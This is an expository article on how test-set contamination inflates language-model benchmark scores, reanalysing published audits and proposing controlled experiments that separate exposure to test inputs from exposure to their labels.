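An audit that flags test items sharing a run of 13 words with the training data doesn't show whether the data also contains their labels. Suppose a quiz benchmark asks, "Which English naturalist sailed around the world on HMS Beagle and later wrote a book about earthworms?" Someone posts the question on a forum, nobody replies, and a crawler copies the page into the training data. The auditors flag the item, although the page never mentions Charles Darwin. They would also flag it if the next line on the page gave the answer. The answer has only two words, and a label like "B" or "positive" has one, so neither can produce a 13-word match by itself.

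The flagged items are therefore usually a mixture. If a share s of them appeared with their labels, then

accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items = s · (effect of labelled exposure) + (1 − s) · (effect of unlabelled exposure) + difference in difficulty

The auditors measure only the left side, which is a single number, so they can't work out the separate terms on the right.

An audit can miss a large effect when the model has seen the labels of only a few flagged items. Suppose a test has 1,000 equally difficult items, and a model would score 60% without contamination. The auditors flag 400 items. The model has seen the labels of 40 of these and gets them all right, but gets only 60% of the other 360 right. Its accuracy on the flagged items is 64%, four points higher than on the clean ones. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points, so the auditors would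 probably conclude that contamination made no difference. If they had examined the 40 items with seen labels separately, they would have found a gap of 40 points.

### How often the labels are there

Dodge and colleagues reported separate match rates for inputs and labels in C4. They counted only exact matches, ignoring capital letters and punctuation:

| Benchmark | Text they searched for | Share found in C4 |
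|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Sentence from Wikipedia | 53.6% |
| QNLI | Question about the sentence | 1.8% |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentence | 11.0% |
| XSum | Reference summary | 15.5% |
| TIFU, short version | Reference summary | 24.9% |
| TIFU, long version | Reference summary | 1.9% |
| LAMA, two subsets | Complete statement of a fact | 4.6% and 5.7% |

Each QNLI input pairs a question with a sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. More than half of the sentences were in C4, but at most 1.8% of the complete inputs could have been. An auditor who searched only for the sentences would greatly overstate the contamination.

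A matched summary may appear without its article, so only the LAMA matches certainly contain both input and label. In LAMA, the model must restore a word removed from a statement, so the complete statement contains both the question and its answer. Dodge and colleagues found no labels that entered C4 through an upload of a finished dataset. They did not measure whether any of these matches raised a model's score.

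Other benchmarks show the opposite pattern. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, examined six multiple-choice tests. They searched Bing for each question joined to its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had indexed the matching pages. For MMLU, they found 24.3% of the items with their answers and 4.8% without. For HellaSwag, the figures were 12.0% and 0.4%. Exam questions often circulate with answers, and a copied HellaSwag passage usually includes the right ending.

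The search method may also have exaggerated the difference. Li and colleagues required a page to be very similar to the question and answer combined. If the answer makes up much of the text, as in HellaSwag, a page with only the question might not meet that requirement, and they would have counted the item as clean.

### When the flagged items are easier

On most benchmarks, GPT-3 scored about the same on the clean subset as on the whole test, even though the audit flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. The exceptions show how much item difficulty can matter.

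One of GPT-3's word tasks was to unscramble letters into a word, such as "alaok" into "koala". GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the flagged items and 37.4% of the clean ones. OpenAI's researchers inspected the matches for this type of task and found few solved puzzles. Most were trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", where the scrambled word is already the answer, so they would have been easy even for a model that had never seen them.

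GPT-3 also did better on the flagged items of PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, scoring 89.9% on them and 79.3% on the rest. Removing the flagged items lowered the overall score by three points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the researchers suspected that questions people copied from web pages were simply easier. They couldn't prove it.

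The audit also flagged a quarter of a German–English translation test. When GPT-3 translated into English, it scored 47.4 BLEU on the flagged sentences and 40.8 on the clean ones. The matches were in one language only, and most were snippets about events in the news. Such unlabelled or answer-only contamination probably doesn't explain the gap of more than six points, since Kocyigit and colleagues later found that 100 copies of the source sentences or the translations alone changed the average score by about one point at most. The flagged sentences were probably easier to translate.

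Differences in difficulty can also hide real contamination. If memorised labels raise the score on the flagged items by five points, but the clean items are easier by the same amount, the two groups will have equal scores. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely to explain their results, because so many of the differences were close to zero and small models showed much the same pattern.

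### Choosing what counts as contaminated

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argued that developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because they drew the line between clean and contaminated items in the wrong place. If the criterion is too strict, contaminated items end up in the clean subset and raise its score. If it is too loose, the auditors flag items because of harmless stock phrases. Singh and colleagues therefore let the scores decide. They defined

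estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean subset

One audit gave each test item a contamination score, such as the fraction of its tokens in the longest passage it shares with the training data, and flagged items that scored above a threshold. It estimated the gain from contamination as accuracy on all items minus accuracy on clean items. This equals the share of flagged items times the gap in accuracy between flagged and clean items. The audit used the threshold at which the gain was largest relative to its standard error.

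They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The results depended heavily on the length of the required match. For PIQA, 33.8% of the items shared a run of ten tokens with Llama's training data, but 67.9% shared a run of eight, and the extra items also contributed to the estimated gain.

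The method is partly circular, as one item from the maths test GSM8K shows. In it, Henry assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, and the model must work out how many wheels he has left. The longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", from a text about 84 cars. The phrase contains no answer, and an answer for 84 cars would probably be wrong for 57. The item's contamination score was 0.115. Singh and colleagues had chosen thresholds of 0.12 for the two smaller Llama models and 0.10 and 0.11 for the two larger ones. The item therefore counted as contaminated only for the two larger models, which were also the only ones to solve it.

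Singh and colleagues think the larger models probably benefited from the match, though they admit single items are hard to judge. But larger models are better at arithmetic, which would explain the result without any contamination. More generally, choosing the threshold with the clearest gain favours criteria that separate easy items from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their analyses as correlational.

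They also partly separated inputs from labels by distinguishing, for HellaSwag and PIQA, matches in the question from matches in the correct answer. Matches in the answer better predicted which items a model got right, as one would expect if labels matter more. But these matches need not come from a copy of the test item. One HellaSwag ending includes the words "a small stone from the flowing river", which could appear in many stories. Training on any of them would make that ending more probable, even if the model had never seen the item.

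### The Llama 3 audit

Llama 3's developers largely followed this approach. They searched for runs of eight tokens and chose a separate threshold for each benchmark. The table gives some of their estimated gains, in points, for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The last column is the gap between flagged and clean items for the largest model, calculated by dividing the gain by the flagged share:

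| Benchmark | Flagged items | 8B | 70B | 405B | Gap, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 17 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 15 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 43 |

PIQA and Natural Questions had almost the same share of flagged items but very different estimated gains. Labels could explain the difference in gains. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, usually with short answers, so most of its eight-token matches probably come from the question alone. The answers in HellaSwag and PIQA are long enough to produce matches themselves.

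The gains on HellaSwag and PIQA hardly changed between 8 and 405 billion parameters, which suggests a different explanation. Larger models memorise labels more readily, so a gain from memorised labels might be expected to grow with model size. OpenAI's researchers had taken a similar result on PIQA as a sign that the flagged items were easier. However, larger models also have less room to improve on tests where they already do well, which could cancel out any growth from memorisation. The audit can't show which explanation is right.

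The BIG-Bench Hard estimate is even harder to interpret. Only 5% of the items were clean, and the benchmark combines 23 tasks. If most of the clean items came from a few hard tasks, the gap would be large even without contamination. For MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, so many items matched that the developers could not make a useful estimate.

### Scores with and without the answer

Li and colleagues compared scores on clean items, items they had found without the answer, and items they had found with it. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models of the original LLaMA family:

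| Model and benchmark | Clean | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, HellaSwag | 76.3 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA 65B, HellaSwag | 88.1 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU | 34.3 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA 65B, MMLU | 63.6 | 48.5 | 65.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that preventing contamination with answers is the key to reducing the problem, since models generally did worse on the question-only items. But if these differences were causal, training on HellaSwag questions alone would have lowered LLaMA 7B's score by almost 19 points, and training on the questions with their answers would have lowered it by more than five. That is hard to believe, especially since the controlled experiments found large gains from exposure to labelled items.

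The groups probably contain different kinds of items. HellaSwag combines how-to articles with descriptions of videos, and the articles are much easier to find on the web. A model may find one kind harder than the other regardless of exposure. People may also be more likely to post answers to exam questions they can solve. The questions that appear without answers would then be harder on average, which could explain the 15-point drop for LLaMA 65B on MMLU.

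The HellaSwag comparison also rests on very few items. Li and colleagues list question-only scores for ten Llama models, and on HellaSwag all ten are multiples of 1/26, so the question-only group probably contained 26 items. With so few, chance would typically move LLaMA 7B's score by about ten points. In another table in the same paper, this model scores 63.9% on clean HellaSwag items and 67.3% on those with answers, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

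Some newer audits don't check the answers. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of their 1-billion-parameter language model for test questions only. The model trained entirely on instructions paired with responses and learned to predict only the responses, so any test question in the data came with a response. That response might have been the correct label, a wrong answer, or the answer to another question about the same passage.

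With matches of 13 tokens, one benchmark, DROP, showed a significant difference. The model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 items with little or no overlap and 85.5 on the 2,960 items with the most. The difference was not significant with matches of 20 tokens. Wang and colleagues reasonably point out that 81.1 is still a strong score. The higher score on the matched items could have come from memorised labels, familiar passages or easier questions, and reading the attached responses would help narrow this down.

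### Detectors that examine the model

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so some researchers look for signs of contamination in the model itself. They may check whether it assigns unusually high probability to a test item, or whether it can complete a question from the first few words. A model that can complete the question has probably memorised it. A memorised label is harder to detect, because the model could also have worked out the right answer. SST-2 is an exception because its public test file has −1 in place of every real label, so a model that follows a test sentence with −1 has probably trained on that file.

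Oren and colleagues developed a test based on the order of the items, which Singh and colleagues briefly describe. A benchmark file lists its items in some fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it to any other. The tester measures how probable the model finds the items in their published order, then shuffles them many times and measures again. In the simplest version of the test,

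p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the file's published order than to any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, which is evidence that the model trained on the file.

Dubey checked whether this test distinguishes labelled from unlabelled contamination. He used AG News, a news-classification dataset, and two versions of Mistral 7B from his experiments with packed text. One had trained on 500 unlabelled test texts and the other on 500 independent texts. He gave the detector the test texts with their labels. The p-value was 0.015 for the model trained on the test texts and 0.33 for the control. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the first model was contaminated, but its score showed no detectable optimistic bias.

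This was a single comparison on one dataset, and a clean model would get a p-value of 0.015 or lower about once in 67 tests. But the result has a plausible explanation, since a model trained on packed text can learn which text tends to follow which without labels. The detector may have been right that the model had seen the test texts, but as Dubey points out, such a result doesn't show that the score is too high.

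The ordering test can also miss contamination that inflates a score. If the test questions appear on separate web pages, each with its answer, a model can memorise every label without learning the order of the file.

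## Experiments that separate the two causes of a higher score

Auditors can't separate the effect of training on test inputs from the effect of training on their labels because they don't choose the model's training data. An experimenter who controls that data can separate them using only a benchmark with known labels, a random split, and the means to train the same model several times.

The experimenter divides the test items at random into two halves, A and B. Items from A may enter the training data, but items from B never do, so B serves as a fresh sample. Seven models then train in the same way, except for a small extra portion of data. The independent items in this table come from the same source as the test set but belong to neither half:

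| Extra training data | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| None (clean control) | Nothing extra |
| Independent inputs | What texts of this kind are like |
| Independent inputs with labels | The same, and how to do the task |
| A's inputs | What texts of this kind are like, and these texts in particular |
| A's inputs with labels | All of the above, and the answer to each item |
| A's inputs and labels, unpaired | These texts and how common each answer is, but not which answer goes with which text |
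| A's inputs with wrong labels | These texts, and a false answer to each |

If independent inputs raise the score above the clean control's, the increase is adaptation gain. If A's inputs raise the score on A by more than independent inputs do, the extra increase is optimistic bias from unlabelled contamination. Adding the labels to A's inputs shows what the labels contribute. The unpaired data contain the same words as the paired data, so any difference in score between the models trained on them must come from the pairing.

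Earlier experiments covered parts of this design. Dubey compared test inputs to independent inputs, while Jiang, Kocyigit and the programming study compared test inputs with and without their labels. None had independent controls for both kinds of contamination.

The models should also train on equal amounts of text, and the unlabelled inputs should have the same prompts as the labelled ones. Otherwise the experimenter could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the label.

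A random split isn't enough if the test contains near-copies of its own items. Bordt and colleagues found that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined contain questions that nearly duplicate each other, or questions whose text includes the answer to another. If one of these questions is in A and its partner is in B, a memorised label can raise both scores, and the measured bias will be too small. Bordt and colleagues removed questions that differed from another question by too few character edits. For reading tests, the experimenter should also keep all questions about one passage in the same half.

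### Measuring the bias

The measure compares the two halves within each model, then compares the models:

bias = (score on A − score on B) for the treated model − (score on A − score on B) for the clean control

The second part corrects for chance differences in difficulty between A and B. If A happens to be two points easier than B, the clean control will also score two points higher on A, and the subtraction removes that difference.

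Here is an invented example in which the halves are equally hard:

| Extra training data | Score on A | Score on B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | – |
| A's inputs | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| A's inputs with labels | 85% | 65% | 20 points |

Training on A's inputs alone raised the scores on A and B by three points each, which is pure adaptation gain. Training on the inputs with their labels raised the score on A by 25 points and the score on B by five. Five of the 25 points therefore come from learning that transfers, and the other 20 are optimistic bias.

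Economists call this kind of measure difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to changes during training by comparing a model's progress on text it has trained on with its progress on other text. The method assumes that, without the training, performance on both would have followed similar trends. This assumption is plausible when the split is random, but less certain when the comparison test is a different benchmark, as when Kocyigit and colleagues compared gains on WMT'23 and WMT'24.

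*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* applies the same formula to GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but replaces half B with GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems. Planting wrong labels shows why this substitution may exaggerate the bias.

### Planting wrong labels

A higher score on A shows that training on A helped, but the model may be answering from memory or from understanding. Training on wrong labels separates the two because they then lead to different answers. Suppose the experimenter trains a model on the line about Lathan and Diggs followed by the wrong label, 0 for "negative". If the model has learned more about film reviews, it should become more likely to answer "positive". If it answers "negative" much more often than the clean control does, it has probably memorized the wrong label.

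In a multiple-choice test with four options, the experimenter can plant one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, as the answer to each item in A. A clean control that gets 60% right will choose the planted option about 13% of the time, a third of its errors. If the treated model chooses it 45% of the time, better understanding can't explain the increase, because it would make the model choose wrong options less often.

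Another possible explanation is that a model trained only on wrong answers learns to avoid the right one, in which case it would choose each of the three wrong options about a third of the time. To test this, the experimenter can also draw wrong options for the items in B, without training on them. Learning to avoid right answers would make the model choose the drawn options more often in both sets, whereas memorising labels would do so only in A. For a task with two classes, it is better to assign A's labels by coin toss and count only the wrong ones, since reversing every label would teach the model to swap the classes.

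Privacy researchers already use mislabelled items to test whether a classifier has memorised its training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that a model that both memorises and generalises will be confident in the planted wrong class only if it trained on the mislabelled item. Two of the methods it tested, which learn largely without labels, gave the planted class for only 1.3% of the mislabelled items. A classifier that is right 88% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes would also give about 1.3%, so the clean control is a better baseline than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

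Counting how often a model gives the planted label can miss weak memorization. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025), a classifier gave the planted label for 100% of the mislabelled items it had trained on. A second model, which learned from the first and never saw those items, gave the planted label for 5.28% of them. It still scored the planted labels highly, though usually not highly enough to choose them. Experimenters should therefore record the probability the model assigns to the planted label as well as its answer.

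The test is especially sensitive when answers are numbers. If the right answer to a maths problem is 42 and the planted one is 4,817, a clean model will almost never produce 4,817. Ten such answers in 500 problems would be convincing evidence that the model memorised the labels, while a two-point rise in accuracy over the same number of problems could easily be chance.

Wei and colleagues ran nearly this test on the Hubble models. WinoGrande sentences come in pairs, where a small change reverses the answer. For example, the missing word in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" is "trophy", but changing "big" to "small" makes it "suitcase". After training on one sentence with its answer, the models did worse on its partner than on unrelated new sentences, probably because they repeated the memorised answer where it was wrong.

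A model that has memorised a GSM8K answer may also repeat it on GSMPlus when the numbers in the problem have changed, which would lower its GSMPlus score and widen the gap between the two tests. Half B avoids this because its items are new problems rather than altered versions of the problems in half A.

The wrong-label model can't replace the others because it shows that a label was memorized, but not how much a correct label would raise the score. A wrong label conflicts with what the model has already learned, and a correct one may not. Its score on B also doesn't show how much wrong labels hurt performance in general. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that image networks pretrained on random labels later learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch. Training on inputs can therefore produce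 some adaptation gain even when their labels are meaningless.

### How many items and training runs

At an accuracy p, with n independent items in each half, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For 60% accuracy and 500 items per half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 3.1 points. The experiment would easily detect the 20-point bias in the invented example, but not a two-point bias. To reduce the standard error to half a point, each half needs 2 × 0.24/0.005², or 19,200 items, and few benchmarks are that large.

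Subtracting the clean control's result makes matters worse if that model answers different questions, because its own chance variation is added. But both models can answer the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, since they tend to find the same questions hard and much of the variation then cancels. If c is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and the bias is small, the standard error of the full measure is about √(2c/n):

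| Comparison | Standard error with 500 items per half | Items per half for a standard error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in one model | 3.1 points | 19,200 |
| Treated model and clean control, different items | 4.4 points | 38,400 |
| Same items, c = 10% | 2.0 points | 8,000 |
| Same items, c = 5% | 1.4 points | 4,000 |

At 60% accuracy, pairing beats the simple comparison of A and B only if c is below 24%. This is a reason to start all the models from the same checkpoint and give them the same data in the same order, as Kocyigit and colleagues did, so that they disagree less.

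The experimenter can further reduce the number of items needed by training one model on A's inputs and another on B's, then testing both models on every item. Each item is then tested once with exposure and once without, and the adaptation gain is the same on average for both models. The estimate of bias is half the difference between the two halves, so its standard error is half as large. With c at 10%, 2,000 items per half are enough to reduce the standard error to half a point.

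If a model chooses its answers partly at random, asking each question several times also reduces the noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the model's score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On a multiple-choice test, the experimenter can reach that limit without repeated sampling by recording the probability the model gives to the right option. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

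All these figures assume that items are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, one model's standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

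More items can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data produce different models, and one may do better on A by chance. If this gives the measured bias a standard deviation of one point across runs, four runs reduce the standard error from this source to half a point, and 16 reduce it to a quarter. Each run should use a new random split. Relying on one run is risky. In Dubey's reanalysis, nearly half of the single-sample experiments pointed to an effect that the full data did not show.

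*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes checks that would suit this experiment. One is to compare two samples that have no true difference. Here, that means training two clean controls with different random seeds and calculating the "bias" of one against the other, which should be close to zero. Another is a positive control, a condition with a known effect, and the model trained on A's inputs with labels can serve as one. If that model shows no bias, the exposure was too weak to show that inputs alone are harmless.

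The last check is to decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible. If the limit is one point in either direction, a standard error of 3.1 points gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about six points each way, so finding "no significant bias" would be only weak evidence that the effect is negligible. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the interval just fits within the limit if the estimate is zero.

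### Conditions to vary

A single set of seven models would answer the question for only one model, one task and one level of exposure. Further experiments should vary the number of copies first, because the effect of labels depends strongly on it. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each test item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so that differences between the groups could not come from easier items being copied more often. Bordt and colleagues left out single copies because in preliminary runs these changed accuracy by only one or two points, within their margin of error. An experiment on inputs alone may have to detect effects at least that small.

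Timing and model size also matter, because models usually remember labels better when they are larger or see the copies late in training. The tasks should cover short labels, long answers and noisy labels. In the statistical examples, inputs alone could bias a score in either direction when the labels were noisy. The experimenter should also test each model with the prompt format used in training and with a different one. A bias that disappears when the format changes probably comes from memorised wording.

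Later fine-tuning can change both the bias and the transferable gain. The contaminated models in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* lost their lead during further clean pretraining and regained it through fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on the separate training set, they led on GSM8K but not on GSMPlus. After reinforcement learning, they led on both, but by less on GSMPlus, so some of that lead was transferable by the difference measure. The leads were mostly between two and four points, and the error bars did not include variation between training runs. The study did not test contamination with questions alone, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning could also bring out a hidden effect of inputs.

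Testing every combination would be expensive, because six kinds of extra data, four numbers of copies, three points in training and three model sizes make 216 treated models, before any repetition. An experimenter can train fewer models by putting several conditions into the same one. They could divide the test set into four groups, add one to the training data with labels, another without labels and a third with wrong labels, and hold out the fourth. Any general improvement affects all four groups, so it cancels when the experimenter compares each added group with the held-out one.

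But conditions that share a model may interfere with each other. *Train Once, Answer All* proposes testing for this by briefly training a partly trained model on the data for one experiment and checking whether the results of the others change. Ten quite different experiments passed this test, but benchmarks failed it. For instance, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. In a shared model, the experimenter could still estimate the bias for each group, but couldn't tell which group's data had produced the adaptation gain. The wrong labels might also make the model worse at the whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of copies, which gave them tighter control but limited them to small models.

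### Spiking the training data

Developers could run part of this experiment in models they already plan to train. In their 2026 paper on correcting contaminated scores, Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" the training data by adding randomly chosen test items a known number of times. Developers then know that the model has seen these items, and can use them to estimate how far accidental contamination has raised a score.

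The correction needs two estimates for each test item. The first, m, is the probability that the item was in the training data. To get it, the developer measures how probable the model finds the item's text, since text it has trained on usually looks more probable, and uses the spiked items to convert this measurement into a probability. The second estimate, c, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. A different model's confidence in the right answer serves as a guide to how hard the item is. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

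corrected score = average of [m · c + (1 − m) · y]

For example, a correct answer to an item with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points. A simpler correction leaves out c and gives less weight to items the model has probably seen.

Wei and colleagues tried both corrections on the simulated MMLU tests described earlier, with the clean Hubble model supplying the true score. The table gives the typical error in points:

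| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight for likely seen items | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |

The method works well for heavy contamination of typical questions. When the training data contains only one copy of each leaked item, the model's probabilities barely distinguish seen items from unseen ones, but the score needs little correction. If the contaminated questions are easy, correction turns a nearly accurate score into a poor one, partly because the estimates of c were off by 16 points on these questions. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't be sure that the correction helps.

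About ten spiked items were enough to calibrate m, but c needed several hundred. Spiked Wikipedia passages also worked in place of test items when contamination was heavy, reducing the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points. At 16 copies, they reduced the error on some tests, such as WinoGrande (from 3.0 to 1.3 points), but not on MMLU.

In its published form, the method can't separate the effects of inputs and labels. All the spiked test items included their answers, so the developer has no examples of exposure to a question alone. The estimate of m also uses the question and answer together. If a question has 80 tokens and the answer is a single letter, the measurement depends almost entirely on the question, so an item that appeared in the training data without its answer will look much like one that appeared with it. The corrected score may still be right on average if c is accurate, but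 it doesn't show whether the labels were in the data.

A developer could add some test items to the training data with labels, some without, and a few with wrong labels, while keeping a random group out. The difference between each group's score and the held-out group's score would estimate the bias directly, without needing m or c. The developer could also measure the probability the model assigns to the question separately from the probability it assigns to the answer given the question. Training on the question alone should mainly raise the question's probability, while memorising a label should raise the probability of that label given the question.

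Ten items would not be enough to measure a small bias from inputs. The developer would need thousands of spiked items, as in any other version of the experiment, and could no longer use them to test that model. But some developers may be willing to do this. Wei and colleagues point out that the team behind the open model Apertus deliberately inserted text into its training data to study memorisation.

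The developer can't measure the adaptation gain with a single spiked model, because the held-out items also benefit from the adaptation. The developer has to train a second model without the spikes, or at least train a branch from an earlier checkpoint without them.
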